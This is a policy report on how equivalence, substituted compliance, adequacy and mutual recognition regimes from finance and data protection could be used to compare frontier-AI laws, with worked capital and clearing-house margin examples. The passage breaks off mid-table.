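# Equivalence and mutual recognition assessments as a way to compare unlike national AI rules

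## What equivalence and mutual recognition are, and why AI rules raise the question

An equivalence assessment is a government's judgement about whether another jurisdiction's rules protect people as well as its own do, even though the two sets of rules differ. If the judgement is favourable, the government can rely on the foreign rules instead of making foreign firms comply with both sets. Mutual recognition means that two or more jurisdictions accept each other's rules, tests or inspections. Financial regulators have used both for decades, and authorities for data protection and product safety have their own versions.

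Governments that regulate advanced AI now face a similar difficulty. Suppose three governments each claim to control the risks of frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. One imposes duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. Another bases its duties on the company's revenue. The third has no binding rules, but its testing institute examines models that developers choose to submit. It is hard to say which government protects its public best, because each uses a different measure and none of these measures shows how well the public is protected.

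The example is only slightly simplified. Illinois's 2026 law uses both compute and revenue. It places duties on anyone who trains a frontier model, and heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. At the US federal level, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found no law that applied to large language models or AI agents as of October 2025.

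### The missing common unit

A common unit is a single measure in which all parties state their commitments. In climate agreements, the unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide. One government can state its target in tonnes, another can check it, and anyone can add up the targets and see whether the sum is enough. Methane first has to be converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet as much over a chosen period, usually a century. Once negotiators accept a conversion, it no longer matters whether a country cuts its emissions with a tax or by closing coal plants.

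AI safety has no agreed unit of this kind. Training compute is the nearest candidate, since it is a number and several laws already use it. It measures how much calculation went into a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do but not to how carefully the developer tested it or guarded it against theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the Illinois thresholds and definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York, but lists a mandatory independent audit among the features that Illinois added. The three states therefore share a unit and nearly the same threshold, but their laws may still protect people to different degrees. How much they differ depends on how much protection an audit adds, which training compute doesn't measure.

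The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. The Illinois threshold is 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed it today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, a government that promised in 2026 to supervise every model above the threshold would have to supervise far more models by 2030 under the same wording.

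Governments presumably care about the probability of serious harm, but that probability is hard to use as a unit for comparing their laws. Legislators can define the harm in numbers. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version with a chamber's amendments written in, before the governor's signature) sets the level at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or losses above $1 billion, from a single incident of certain kinds. Measuring how much a given law lowers the chance of such an incident is harder. These incidents are too rare for anyone to compare rates between countries, and a year without one is weak evidence that the rules worked.

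AI laws overlap, and firms have to deal with all of them. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations around AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and argue that firms no longer know which ones to follow. Google's philanthropic arm funded their work, and a large developer like Google has an interest in fewer duplicate rules, but the overlap is visible in the statutes themselves. A government that wants to reduce it without giving up protection has to judge whether another jurisdiction's rules achieve the same purpose as its own. Regulators in other fields have four main legal instruments for acting on such a judgement.

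### Four instruments

The vocabulary is unsettled. For *The Magnificent Seven*, a 2024 article on cross-border financial services, the barrister Foster reviewed legislation and literature and spoke to officials. The terms "exemption", "relief", "equivalence", "substitution", "recognition" and "deference" kept recurring, but it was unclear whether everyone meant the same thing by them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, uses "deference" as the umbrella term. Its *Market Fragmentation & Cross-border Regulation* (2019) applies the term to any reliance that authorities place on one another when they regulate or supervise firms across borders.

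An **equivalence decision** is a formal finding, usually made by one side alone, that a foreign regime achieves the same outcomes as one's own. An outcome is the protection a rule exists to secure, as distinct from the rule's wording or method. The government body that makes the finding is the assessing authority. The regime it judges, called the assessed regime, includes supervision and enforcement as well as the written rules. In EU financial law, the assessing authority is the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission says it must verify that the foreign rules are legally binding, that competent authorities supervise them effectively, and that they achieve the same results as the EU's.

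Some equivalence decisions benefit EU firms rather than foreign ones. Under one type, an EU bank gets more favourable capital requirements for its exposures in an equivalent country. Under a few others, a foreign firm may serve EU clients without opening a branch. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), its fullest statement of policy on the subject, calls these decisions "unilateral and discretionary", so even a country that can show that it meets every criterion has no right to a favourable decision, or even to an assessment.

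**Substituted compliance** is the US practice of letting a firm meet a domestic duty by obeying a comparable foreign rule. Foster traces the idea to a paper by Tafara and Peterson, who proposed that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) assess a foreign jurisdiction's standards and then grant relief to individual firms that applied for it. The domestic duty stays in force, which may be why IOSCO classifies substituted compliance under "national treatment", where the host regulator keeps direct oversight, and puts recognition of equivalent regimes in a separate category. Foster groups substitution and equivalence together. The distinction affects which regulator can act when something goes wrong, though it may look academic to a firm that has to follow only one rulebook.

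An **adequacy decision** is a finding that a foreign jurisdiction protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page sets out four steps: the Commission makes a proposal, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national data protection authorities) gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts the decision. Companies can then send personal data to that country as they would within the EU.

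In **mutual recognition**, the acceptance is reciprocal. Some arrangements cover the rules themselves, so a firm licensed at home can operate abroad under that licence. Narrower ones cover only conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets given requirements. Under these, Foster notes, a country trusts the other side's testing bodies without deferring to its rules. Foster also found that there are few mutual recognition agreements for financial services, even though Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services allows them.

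| | Equivalence decision (EU finance) | Substituted compliance (US finance) | Adequacy decision (EU data protection) | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The European Commission, usually on technical advice from EU supervisory authorities | The US regulator that administers the domestic rule | The European Commission, with an opinion from the data protection board and approval by EU countries | All parties, by agreement |
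| **What they compare** | Rules and supervision in one area of finance | Particular foreign requirements, and their supervision, with particular US ones | Data protection rules, their enforcement and government access to data | Rules and supervision, or only the competence of testing and inspection bodies |
| **Legal effect** | EU authorities can rely on a firm's compliance with the foreign rules | The firm meets its US duty by obeying the foreign rule | Personal data flow without further safeguards | Each side accepts the other's licences, test results or certificates |
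| **Must the other side reciprocate?** | Not as a general rule, though the Commission considers how the country treats EU firms | Not as a general rule, though regulators usually want a cooperation arrangement | No | Yes |
| **How it ends** | It expires, or the Commission withdraws it | The regulator amends or withdraws its decision | The Commission suspends or withdraws it, or the EU's Court of Justice annuls it | A party terminates under the terms of the agreement |

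The distinction between unilateral and mutual recognition is less clear in practice. The EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection systems in 2019, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue*, and each did so under its own law. IOSCO's toolkit also includes passporting, in which a single authorisation gives access to several national markets. Passporting requires a common set of rules, so it is little help to governments whose rules differ.

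### Where the practice came from

Foster traces recognition in Europe to the Common Market and the *Cassis de Dijon* case, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1979. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol. Rewe, a German retailer, wanted to import a French blackcurrant liqueur with between 15 and 20%, and the German authorities refused to let Rewe sell it. The Court held that a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state should in general be free to enter another, unless the importing state had a compelling reason such as public health or consumer protection. Germany cited both. On consumer protection, the Court answered that a label stating the alcohol content would be enough. This was a small-scale comparison of outcomes, in which the judges identified the purpose of the German rule and then looked for another way to achieve it.

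*Cassis* applied between countries that shared a court, so the EU needed something else for dealing with the rest of the world. At first, its motive was as much bargaining as protection. Equivalence first appeared in EU law in the second banking directive of 1989, according to ECMI (2020), a policy brief from the European Capital Markets Institute. Legislators wanted to ensure that foreign firms did not have better access to the EU than EU firms had abroad.

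Agreements on trade in goods worked differently. In 1998 the EU signed mutual recognition agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These mainly used the narrow kind of recognition, in which a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's requirements, so neither side had to decide whether the other's safety rules were adequate.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed on a programme of reform, but each wrote its own version. In a 2019 IOSCO survey of its board, answered by 25 of 37 members and observers, regulators said this had led to overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements, different starting dates, and some jurisdictions applying their own rules abroad to firms whose home countries had not yet legislated. In 2013 the G20 leaders had called for regulators to defer to each other where the quality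 of regulation and enforcement justified it, "based on similar outcomes". IOSCO reported in 2019 that such deference had increased significantly. Its report relies largely on regulators' accounts of their own conduct, but the EU's record is consistent with it.

In July 2019 the Commission counted over 280 equivalence decisions for more than 30 countries, under about 40 legal provisions. This is still the figure usually cited, but it should be cited with its date because the number can fall as well as rise. The Commission's overview page, last updated on 23 December 2025, lists decisions law by law and gives no total. For banking, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) gives a more recent count of 26 equivalent jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the Faroe Islands. Each equivalence decision applies only to a particular set of rules. In 2019, for example, the Commission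 found Argentina's banking regime equivalent but repealed its equivalence finding on Argentina's rules for credit rating agencies.

### The AI laws in question

On the AI side, this report compares five instruments. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers can follow the Act's voluntary Code of Practice for these models to show that they meet those duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

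Illinois legislators have also borrowed the idea of equivalence from financial regulators. The "interoperability" section of SB 315's engrossed text would let a developer comply with the state law by following federal rules that a state agency has designated as substantially equivalent.

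## Choosing the test and the outcomes to compare

Illinois legislators chose the phrase "substantially equivalent". Other laws use similar phrases, but they don't all mean the same thing. Before an assessing authority studies a foreign regime, it has to decide how close that regime must come to its own and which outcomes to compare. Legislatures usually settle the first question by writing a legal test. They leave much of the second, which can matter more, to officials.

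### How close is close enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an "adequate" level of protection in the country receiving personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2015 *Schrems* judgment that this means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. A country can meet this test without copying EU law. In *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reviewed recent changes to UK law and accepted some of them, including one that exempts researchers from the duty to tell people how their data is used. But the Board insisted on an independent supervisory authority and on rights that people can enforce.

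After Brexit, the UK kept the EU's standard of "essentially equivalent" protection, although those words did not appear in the main provisions of the UK's version of the GDPR, as Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data Use and Access Act* points out. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that standard. Since 5 February 2026, a minister has been able to approve a country if its protection is "not materially lower than the standard of the protection provided for data subjects" in UK law, which allows a small shortfall. Under the Act, the minister compares protection "taken as a whole", so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

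The UK minister must still consider a list of factors, but the EDPB noticed several omissions from the new list. The old one included government access to data, effective and enforceable rights, and one or more independent supervisory authorities. The new one has "an authority responsible for enforcing" data protection, without the word "independent", and adds the country's "constitution, traditions and culture". The list isn't exhaustive, so a minister may consider independence anyway, but a country whose data authority takes orders from its government could plausibly pass the UK test and fail the EU one.

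This also affects the EU, because European data sent to the UK might then reach a country that the UK approves but the EU would refuse. The EDPB asked the Commission to explain how it had assessed the new test and to monitor its use. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK, again finding UK safeguards essentially equivalent, according to EUbusiness' *EU renews decisions on free and safe flow of personal data* (2025). An authority that recognises another regime therefore takes on some of the risk of whatever that regime recognises.

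For financial rules, the European Commission said in its 2019 policy statement that foreign regimes must "ensure in full the outcomes as set out in" the EU framework, but need not be identical to it. Read literally, "in full" rules out even the small shortfall that the UK's data test allows. In practice, the Commission has more flexibility because it can recognise part of a regime, attach conditions or set a time limit.

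The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates dealers in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. A dealer based abroad may meet US capital requirements by obeying its home country's, but only if the CFTC has issued a comparability determination for that country under its rule 23.106, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. One factor the CFTC may consider is whether the foreign requirements achieve "comparable outcomes". This is a looser test than achieving outcomes "in full", and the CFTC can attach conditions to address a gap, as it did for certain EU dealers in its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024).

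California's test for AI rules is narrower. A state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, according to the provision's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. California can accept nonbinding guidance because a developer that opts for the federal standard and then falls short of it breaks state law.

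The table compares what the five tests would probably do with some hypothetical regimes.

| Test | Would let through | Would stop |
|---|---|---|
| **"Essentially equivalent"** (EU data protection) | A country that secures the same rights through differently designed laws | A country with good rules whose data authority isn't independent |
| **"Not materially lower"** (UK data protection) | That same country, if its protection as a whole is strong enough | A country with an independent authority but clearly weaker protection overall |
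| **"Ensure in full the outcomes"** (EU finance) | A regime with unfamiliar methods and the same results | A non-binding code, even a detailed one |
| **"Comparable outcomes"** (CFTC) | The finished parts of a half-finished regime | The unfinished parts, however strong the rest |
| **"Substantially equivalent to, or stricter than"** (California) | Non-binding federal guidance with a similar reporting standard | A regime whose inspectors learn of incidents themselves, with no reporting standard to compare |

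The CFTC's row reflects its practice as well as its wording. In its early swaps determinations, it compared individual foreign requirements with individual US ones, according to the final report of IOSCO's task force on cross-border regulation (2015). Many countries had not finished writing their rules, so the CFTC could not sensibly judge whole regimes.

The result of an assessment can depend on the unit of comparison. Suppose an authority could score protection on three outcomes, with its own regime at 100 on each and a foreign regime at 130, 100 and 80. The foreign average is about 103, so the regime passes a test of protection as a whole, but it fails a test that requires equal protection on every outcome. An authority that goes requirement by requirement would accept the foreign rules on the first two outcomes and keep its own rule for the third. If the third outcome carries 60% of the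 weight and the others 20% each, the foreign total drops to 94, and the verdict depends on whether a six-point shortfall is "material", a term the UK provisions don't define. No authority scores regimes this way, but any authority that judges protection as a whole has to weigh the parts somehow, and it can do so without disclosing the weights.

"Or stricter than" has the same problem, because it is easy to apply only when one rule is at least as demanding as the other in every respect. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A federal rule might allow three days but cover only incidents in which someone died. That rule would be stricter on timing but laxer on scope, and the provision includes no method for weighing one against the other.

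### From outcomes to a verdict

IOSCO's 2015 account of how authorities assess foreign regimes is based on a survey of 37 regulators. It sets out four steps: identify the outcomes, select measures of whether the foreign regime achieves them, gather material, and evaluate it. IOSCO presented these steps as a description of what regulators said they do, not as guidance.

The authority first chooses outcomes that are relevant to the activity and that it can achieve itself. Requiring outcomes it can achieve prevents the authority from holding foreigners to a standard that its own regime doesn't meet. The regulators commonly named investor protection, market integrity and the reduction of systemic risk (the risk that one failure spreads through the financial system). The choice can depend on who is exposed. For example, when the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) considers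 exempting foreign firms that serve only wholesale clients, it focuses on market integrity and systemic risk rather than investor protection.

"Investor protection" is too broad for anyone to observe directly, so in the second step the authority selects measures. IOSCO listed the eight most common:

- a general reading of the foreign securities law
- a close reading of the rules for the activity in question, as written and as applied
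- safeguards for investors, such as compensation schemes
- the regulator's capacity to enforce the rules
- its supervision of firms
- its legal power to cooperate with foreign authorities, and its record of doing so
- the country's results in assessments by bodies such as the International Monetary Fund
- its membership of international organisations

Most regulators combine several of these and weight them differently. Some consider supervision important while others do not assess it, so two authorities could choose the same outcome to compare, study the same country and legitimately disagree.

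The third step is mostly reading and conversation. IOSCO's *Good Practices on Processes for Deference* (2020) describes a typical sequence in which the authority sends a questionnaire, reviews the answers and asks further questions. This can be slow. Before ASIC and the SEC recognised each other's rules for market operators and broker-dealers, one senior ASIC official spent two and a half months on a desk review, and an ASIC executive then spent a month at the SEC. Regulators also told IOSCO that they often lacked the expertise to judge a foreign regime, and that translations could miss a rule's purpose.

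In the fourth step, the authority evaluates the material, where possible against benchmarks. It can use an existing benchmark, such as a grade of "broadly implemented" from an international assessment. This saves work, but the authority then depends on a judgement whose quality it cannot verify. Or it can compare the foreign rules with its own, though IOSCO found no consensus on which benchmarks to use for this or how many. If the rules differ, the authority may be able to narrow the scope of recognition. ASIC and the SEC found that their rules on the treatment of retail clients differed, so they limited recognition to Australian wholesale clients. For Islamic investment funds, Hong Kong and Malaysia instead generally applied whichever requirement was stricter. This protects investors on both sides, but a fund that must meet the stricter rule each time benefits much less from recognition.

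IOSCO's *Good Practices on Processes for Deference* (2020) contains eleven optional recommendations, four of which are relevant to choosing the test and outcomes. One is that authorities consider how to make their process transparent, for instance by discussing criteria and methodology with the other side at the start. IOSCO included it after some regulators complained that they did not know what criteria others were using to judge them. Under another, an outcomes-based assessment might cover the legal framework, supervision, enforcement and any existing analyses. The authority may still review the foreign legislation thoroughly, but it need not expect the two sets of rules to match line by line.

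The third practice is to consider the nature and degree of the risk that foreign firms pose. An authority might expect closer alignment from the home regime of a systemically important firm than from that of a small one. The European Commission likewise may expect "stronger assurances" from countries whose firms or markets EU participants use heavily. Two countries with identical laws could therefore receive different verdicts under the same test. That is defensible, since a mistake about the larger market would do more damage, but it means that the wording of a legal test doesn't fully determine how strict it is. The sixth practice is to consider partial or conditional recognition when a full finding isn't justified.

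### One outcome at three levels

An authority still has to decide how specifically to state the outcome. IOSCO noted only that outcomes may have "varying degrees of specificity". The theft of model weights shows why this matters. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. California's law requires large frontier developers to describe their cybersecurity protections for unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Suppose a government wants to know whether three foreign regimes protect weights as well as its own does. The first requires developers to publish a description of their security. The second requires a fixed list of controls, such as encrypting the weights and having two people approve any copy. The third has no list, but each year a government team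 tries to steal the weights, and the developer must fix whatever let the team in.

| The outcome as the authority states it | Published description | List of controls | Annual attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers manage the security of their weights** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Developers apply every control on a named list** | Fail | Pass, if the lists match | Fail, unless they happen to match |
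| **A well-funded criminal group could not copy the weights within a month** | Unknown | Unknown until someone tests it | Pass, if the team was as capable as such a group and failed |

The first statement is so general that almost any government with a policy on the subject would pass, even one whose developers have poor security but describe it accurately. The second is so specific that it lists controls instead of describing an outcome. It would reject a developer that keeps its weights in a sealed facility with no outside connection if that developer lacked some control on the list. Such lists also go out of date as attackers learn new methods.

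The third statement comes closest to the protection that people want. The authority can use it to distinguish good security from bad without dictating the method, and can adjust it by naming a weaker attacker, such as a lone hacker, or a stronger one, such as a state intelligence service. But the authority needs evidence that it can't get from reading the law. Someone has to attack the developer's systems, or at least inspect them closely, and the authority has to know how skilled the attackers were, how long they had, and whether the systems have changed since. Developers will be reluctant to show a foreign government where their defences are weak.

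The absence of reported thefts is poor evidence that none occurred, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights. The law may also not require developers to report some thefts they do notice. A bill analysis for the California State Assembly lists unauthorised access to weights and their removal among critical safety incidents, but the definition covers only cases that result in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have nothing to report under that heading if a spy stole its weights and nobody was hurt.

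The authority's own regime may not pass either. If its law requires only a published description, the authority has no basis for saying that its own developers could hold off a criminal group, let alone a state. IOSCO's condition that the outcome must be achievable at home would require the authority to test its own developers first or choose a weaker outcome.

In this example, the wording of the outcome determines most of the verdicts before anyone has examined a foreign developer's security. An authority that wants to approve a trading partner can choose the first statement, one that wants to keep foreign firms out can choose the second, and both can claim to have compared outcomes. The wording could also have changed the result in *Cassis de Dijon*. If the judges had decided that the German rule was meant to keep liqueurs strong rather than to inform buyers, no label would have been enough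 to allow the French drink to be sold in Germany.

An authority that picks an outcome as broad as investor protection still has to decide what that outcome means when it selects benchmarks. Regulators have no agreed method for selecting them, and outsiders find it harder to see what happened at that stage. IOSCO's advice to discuss criteria at the start helps only if those criteria include the exact statement of the outcome and the evidence that would satisfy it. As a further safeguard, the authority could repeat the assessment with a slightly broader and a slightly narrower statement. If the verdict changes, it should have to explain why it preferred its version.

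Detailed international standards can take some of this choice away from individual authorities. Regulators in Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan coordinated their assessments of one another's rules on margin, the collateral that parties to a derivative post against default. They used a common questionnaire and shared information in joint calls, though each made its own decisions. They told IOSCO that coordinating was efficient, and that it was possible because the international standards were detailed enough to leave each country little discretion.

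In a consultation report by IOSCO (2014), some regulators favoured more detailed standards that could serve as benchmarks, while others feared that such benchmarks would discourage countries from setting higher requirements. Governments have not agreed on any standard, detailed or general, for the security of model weights, so each assessing authority would have to decide for itself which attacker to test against and what evidence to accept.

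## Comparing rules written in different measures: capital and clearing-house margin

Two financial rules can use the same number to measure different things, so they can be hard to compare even though they are more numerical than rules on the security of model weights. US and EU law both require certain dealers to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, but the same dealer can need much more capital under one law than under the other. The CFTC faced this problem when it compared foreign capital rules for swap dealers with its own, and the European Commission faced it when it had to decide whether US clearing houses collect enough collateral.

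### The capital orders of 2024

Capital is the money that a firm's owners, and some of its long-term lenders, stand to lose before anyone else does. A swap dealer with enough capital can take heavy losses and still pay what it owes on its contracts. In June 2024 the CFTC announced four orders granting substituted compliance with US capital and reporting requirements to dealers in Japan, Mexico, the UK, and France and Germany. Fifteen dealers were eligible: six in the UK, three in Japan, three in Mexico, and three in France and Germany combined.

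The EU order began with an application from three trade associations in September 2021. They had to describe the aims of the EU rules, show how specific provisions covered the same subjects as the US ones, and explain how EU authorities supervise and enforce them. According to the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024), staff checked the application against the laws it cited and obtained translations of French and German provisions where necessary. The applicants could then correct the CFTC's description of those laws. Relying on applicants saves the authority work, but firms that want a favourable decision have little reason to point out weaknesses in their home rules. The CFTC published a proposal in June 2023 and approved the final order in June 2024, 33 months after the application.

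US law lets these dealers choose among three ways of calculating capital. The CFTC compared the EU rules with only one, the "bank-based approach", because the applicants asked for no other comparison. The choice was natural, since that approach and the EU rules both follow standards from the Basel Committee, the main international body of bank supervisors, but it probably also made a favourable finding more likely.

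Both sets of rules use risk-weighted assets, so safe assets count for less than risky ones. Under the EU rules, for instance, a claim on a member state's central bank counts for nothing, and a claim on a company without a credit rating generally counts in full. Both also emphasize common equity, which is mainly shares and retained profits and takes losses first.

| | US bank-based approach | EU bank rules |
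|---|---|---|
| **Fixed minimum** | $20 million of common equity | €5 million of common equity |
| **Total capital** | 8% of risk-weighted assets | 8%, plus a buffer of 2.5% |
| **Common equity** | 6.5% | 4.5%, plus the same 2.5% buffer |
| **Operational risk in the risk-weighted total** | Only for dealers that use approved credit-risk models | Always |
| **Test based on swap margin** | 8% of uncleared swap margin | None |
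| **Liquidity** | A risk management programme | A programme, plus liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress |

The CFTC noted that EU dealers must in effect hold 10.5% capital, compared with 8% for US dealers. The EU percentage also applies to a wider base, since it includes operational risk (losses from causes such as failed systems and staff errors). But only the US also requires a dealer's capital to be at least 8% of its uncleared swap margin. That margin is roughly the collateral the dealer would have to collect from its counterparties on swaps that don't go through a clearing house. US dealers must meet every requirement, so the most demanding one determines how much capital they need.

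A made-up example shows how this can change which regime is stricter. Suppose a dealer has $1 billion of risk-weighted assets for market and credit risk, and operational risk adds another $100 million under the EU rules. The US percentage test requires $80 million of capital, while the EU rules require 10.5% of $1.1 billion, or $115.5 million. If the dealer's uncleared swap margin is $1 billion, the US margin test also requires $80 million, so the EU rules are stricter. If the margin is $2 billion, that test requires $160 million, which exceeds the EU requirement. The US rules become stricter once margin passes about $1.44 billion, so which regime requires more capital depends on what the dealer trades.

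### Gaps and conditions

The CFTC treated the difference between the fixed minimums, five million euros and $20 million, as a real gap. Its order therefore requires EU dealers to hold the euro equivalent of $20 million in common equity at all times. The three eligible dealers already held much more than that and did not have to raise capital, but the condition would also apply to a smaller dealer that entered the market later.

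The missing margin test was harder to deal with, because the CFTC couldn't simply compare two amounts. It pointed out that EU dealers hold capital against operational risk and must meet liquidity requirements, which the US rules lack. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that the CFTC should have checked whether these EU requirements would produce enough capital to match the US test. The CFTC declined. It called the margin test "a proxy, not an exact measure" of several kinds of risk, and said other jurisdictions could cover the same risks in other ways.

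The CFTC was right that one rough measure doesn't have to reproduce another. But Better Markets was asking for a fairly modest calculation. Only three dealers were involved, and the CFTC could have asked them how much capital they would need under each set of rules. The answers would have shown whether the EU requirement was, say, 5% or 50% lower for those dealers, though not how much capital is enough. Without those figures, the finding on this point rests on both regimes addressing the same risks.

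The CFTC used similar reasoning in its reply to another commenter, William Harrington, who wanted it to ban dealers from using a clause that moves the dealer down the queue for payment if it defaults. US margin rules address the risk this clause creates, but Harrington argued that foreign rules exempt many of the swaps concerned. The CFTC acknowledged that some swaps might be exempt from margin requirements abroad, but answered that both capital regimes require more capital for swaps without collateral. This shows that the two capital requirements move in the same direction, but not whether they are the same size.

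The final order has 26 conditions. Seven define which dealers qualify, ten require them to notify US authorities of particular events, two require copies of financial reports, and two are administrative. The other five impose duties modelled on US rules. Only one of these five, the $20 million floor, sets an amount of capital. A dealer can't qualify by voluntarily following EU rules that don't legally bind it.

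Better Markets called the conditions a "de facto admission" that the two regimes were not comparable. The CFTC answered that its regulations allow it to attach conditions and that most of these only secure eligibility and information. They disagree partly about what "comparable" describes. The EU's fixed minimum was plainly not comparable by itself, but the EU rules together with the US floor arguably were. Protecting the US market depends on the combination. But a favourable decision with conditions attached could mislead a government that wanted to know how good the EU's rules were by themselves.

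All the serious objections to the order came from outside the CFTC. All five commissioners voted for it, and their statements contain little criticism. Caroline Pham supported it as appropriate "on balance" and thanked staff for addressing earlier concerns about the conditions on notices. Kristin Johnson emphasised that the agency, which retains its enforcement powers over the dealers, would keep supervising them.

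### A French dealer under different rules

Goldman Sachs Paris was one of the four dealers in the original application. In March 2024 it had to move from the EU's bank rules to a separate regime for smaller investment firms. The CFTC had not assessed that regime, so it left the firm out of the 2024 order. Goldman Sachs Paris submitted its own application that September, and the CFTC approved it 20 months later in another *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2026).

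This comparison was more difficult because the investment-firm rules don't set capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A firm calculates three amounts and must hold the highest:

- a permanent minimum of €750,000
- a quarter of its relevant spending in the previous year
- the sum of its "K-factors", which are charges for particular activities and exposures

For Goldman Sachs Paris, the K-factors produce the highest figure. One K-factor covers possible losses on the firm's trading positions, and another the risk that its trading partners default. A third, for operational risk, is normally 0.1% of the value of the firm's daily cash trades and 0.01% of the value of its derivatives trades.

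The CFTC compared these components with their US counterparts and found that the rules for trading positions differ mostly in presentation. Suppose a US dealer holds $250,000 of shares. The standard US charge is 15%, or $37,500. The US rules multiply this by 12.5 to get a risk-weighted amount of $468,750, then require capital of 8% of that amount, which is again $37,500. The investment-firm rules skip both steps and add the charge directly to the total. Both sets of rules therefore require capital equal to the full charge, even though the percentage is 8% in one and 100% in the other. The CFTC also judged the charges themselves comparable.

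Both regimes let firms with permission calculate the charge for trading positions with their own statistical models, and both set the same specification for those models. The model must estimate the loss that price movements over ten days should exceed only 1% of the time. It must use at least a year of data, and the firm must run a second version on data from a period of financial stress. For the risk that a trading partner defaults, both regimes use versions of a standard Basel formula.

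Operational risk enters the two calculations differently. Under the investment-firm rules, the charge always adds to the total, while the US margin test affects the requirement only when it gives the highest figure. The CFTC accepted this difference but not the €750,000 minimum, and again required $20 million of common equity.

The CFTC was more lenient about the composition of capital. In the US percentage test, common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, must make up 6.5 of the 8 percentage points, or about 81%. The investment-firm rules require 56%. The CFTC nevertheless called the composition of capital "consistent" under the two regimes, because both accept similar types of capital and require that common equity form a large part of it. An authority that compared the rules requirement by requirement might well have added a condition.

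The finding also relies on a forecast, because the EU planned to replace its current method for market-risk models in January 2027. The CFTC compared the new method in outline and said it expected the regimes to stay aligned, given coordination within the Basel Committee. It limited the order to France, whose legislation and supervisor it had reviewed, so a similar firm in another EU country would have to apply separately.

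### Gross and net margin

The second case concerns clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade so that neither has to worry about the other's solvency. In return, a clearing house collects margin against default. It deals directly only with its members, mostly large financial firms, which trade for themselves and for clients.

Under EU law, a foreign clearing house can serve EU members only if the Commission has found its home regime equivalent. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, advised on the US regime in September 2013. In October 2014 the Commission adopted its first favourable decisions, for Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. EU Reporter's *First 'equivalence' decisions for central counterparty regulatory regimes adopted* quotes the responsible commissioner, Michel Barnier, as saying that talks with the US regulators were continuing. The Commission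 and the CFTC announced a common approach in February 2016, and the equivalence decision followed on 15 March, two and a half years after ESMA's advice.

Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR*, a legal briefing, names two differences that had held up the decision. The first was the liquidation period, the time the rules assume a clearing house will need to sell a defaulter's positions. For exchange-traded contracts, such as futures, the EU required margin to cover at least two days of price movements, and the US required one. For most other derivatives, both required five days.

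The second difference was in the margin for clients' positions. The US required clearing houses to collect it gross, so a member had to post margin for each client's position separately. The EU let members post it net, after offsetting clients' positions against each other. If one client has bet that the oil price will rise and another that it will fall, their gains and losses partly cancel out, so net margin is lower.

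The EU rule gives more protection against a slow sale, because one day's margin may run out if selling a defaulter's positions takes two days. The US rule gives more protection when offsetting positions are separated. A clearing house that relies on netting assumes that clients' positions will stay together, but after a member defaults, the client who bet on a fall may move to another member, leaving the clearing house with the other client's position and too little margin to cover it.

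A simple model, in which margin is proportional to the size of the position and to the square root of the liquidation period, shows how much the rules differ. The square root comes from treating each day's price change as independent of the last. The variance over two days is then double that over one day, so the typical movement, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1.41 times as large. In this model, one contract with a one-day liquidation period needs one unit of margin.

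Suppose a member has two clients, one long 100 contracts (it gains if the price rises) and the other short 60 (it gains if the price falls). The US rule requires gross margin for one day, which is 100 + 60 = 160 units. The EU rule requires net margin for two days, which is 40 × 1.41, or about 57 units, because the net position is 40 contracts. The US figure is nearly three times as large. If both clients are long instead, the US figure is still 160, but the net position is 160 contracts and the EU figure rises to about 226.

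| Positions | US rule | EU rule | Which collects more |
|---|---|---|---|
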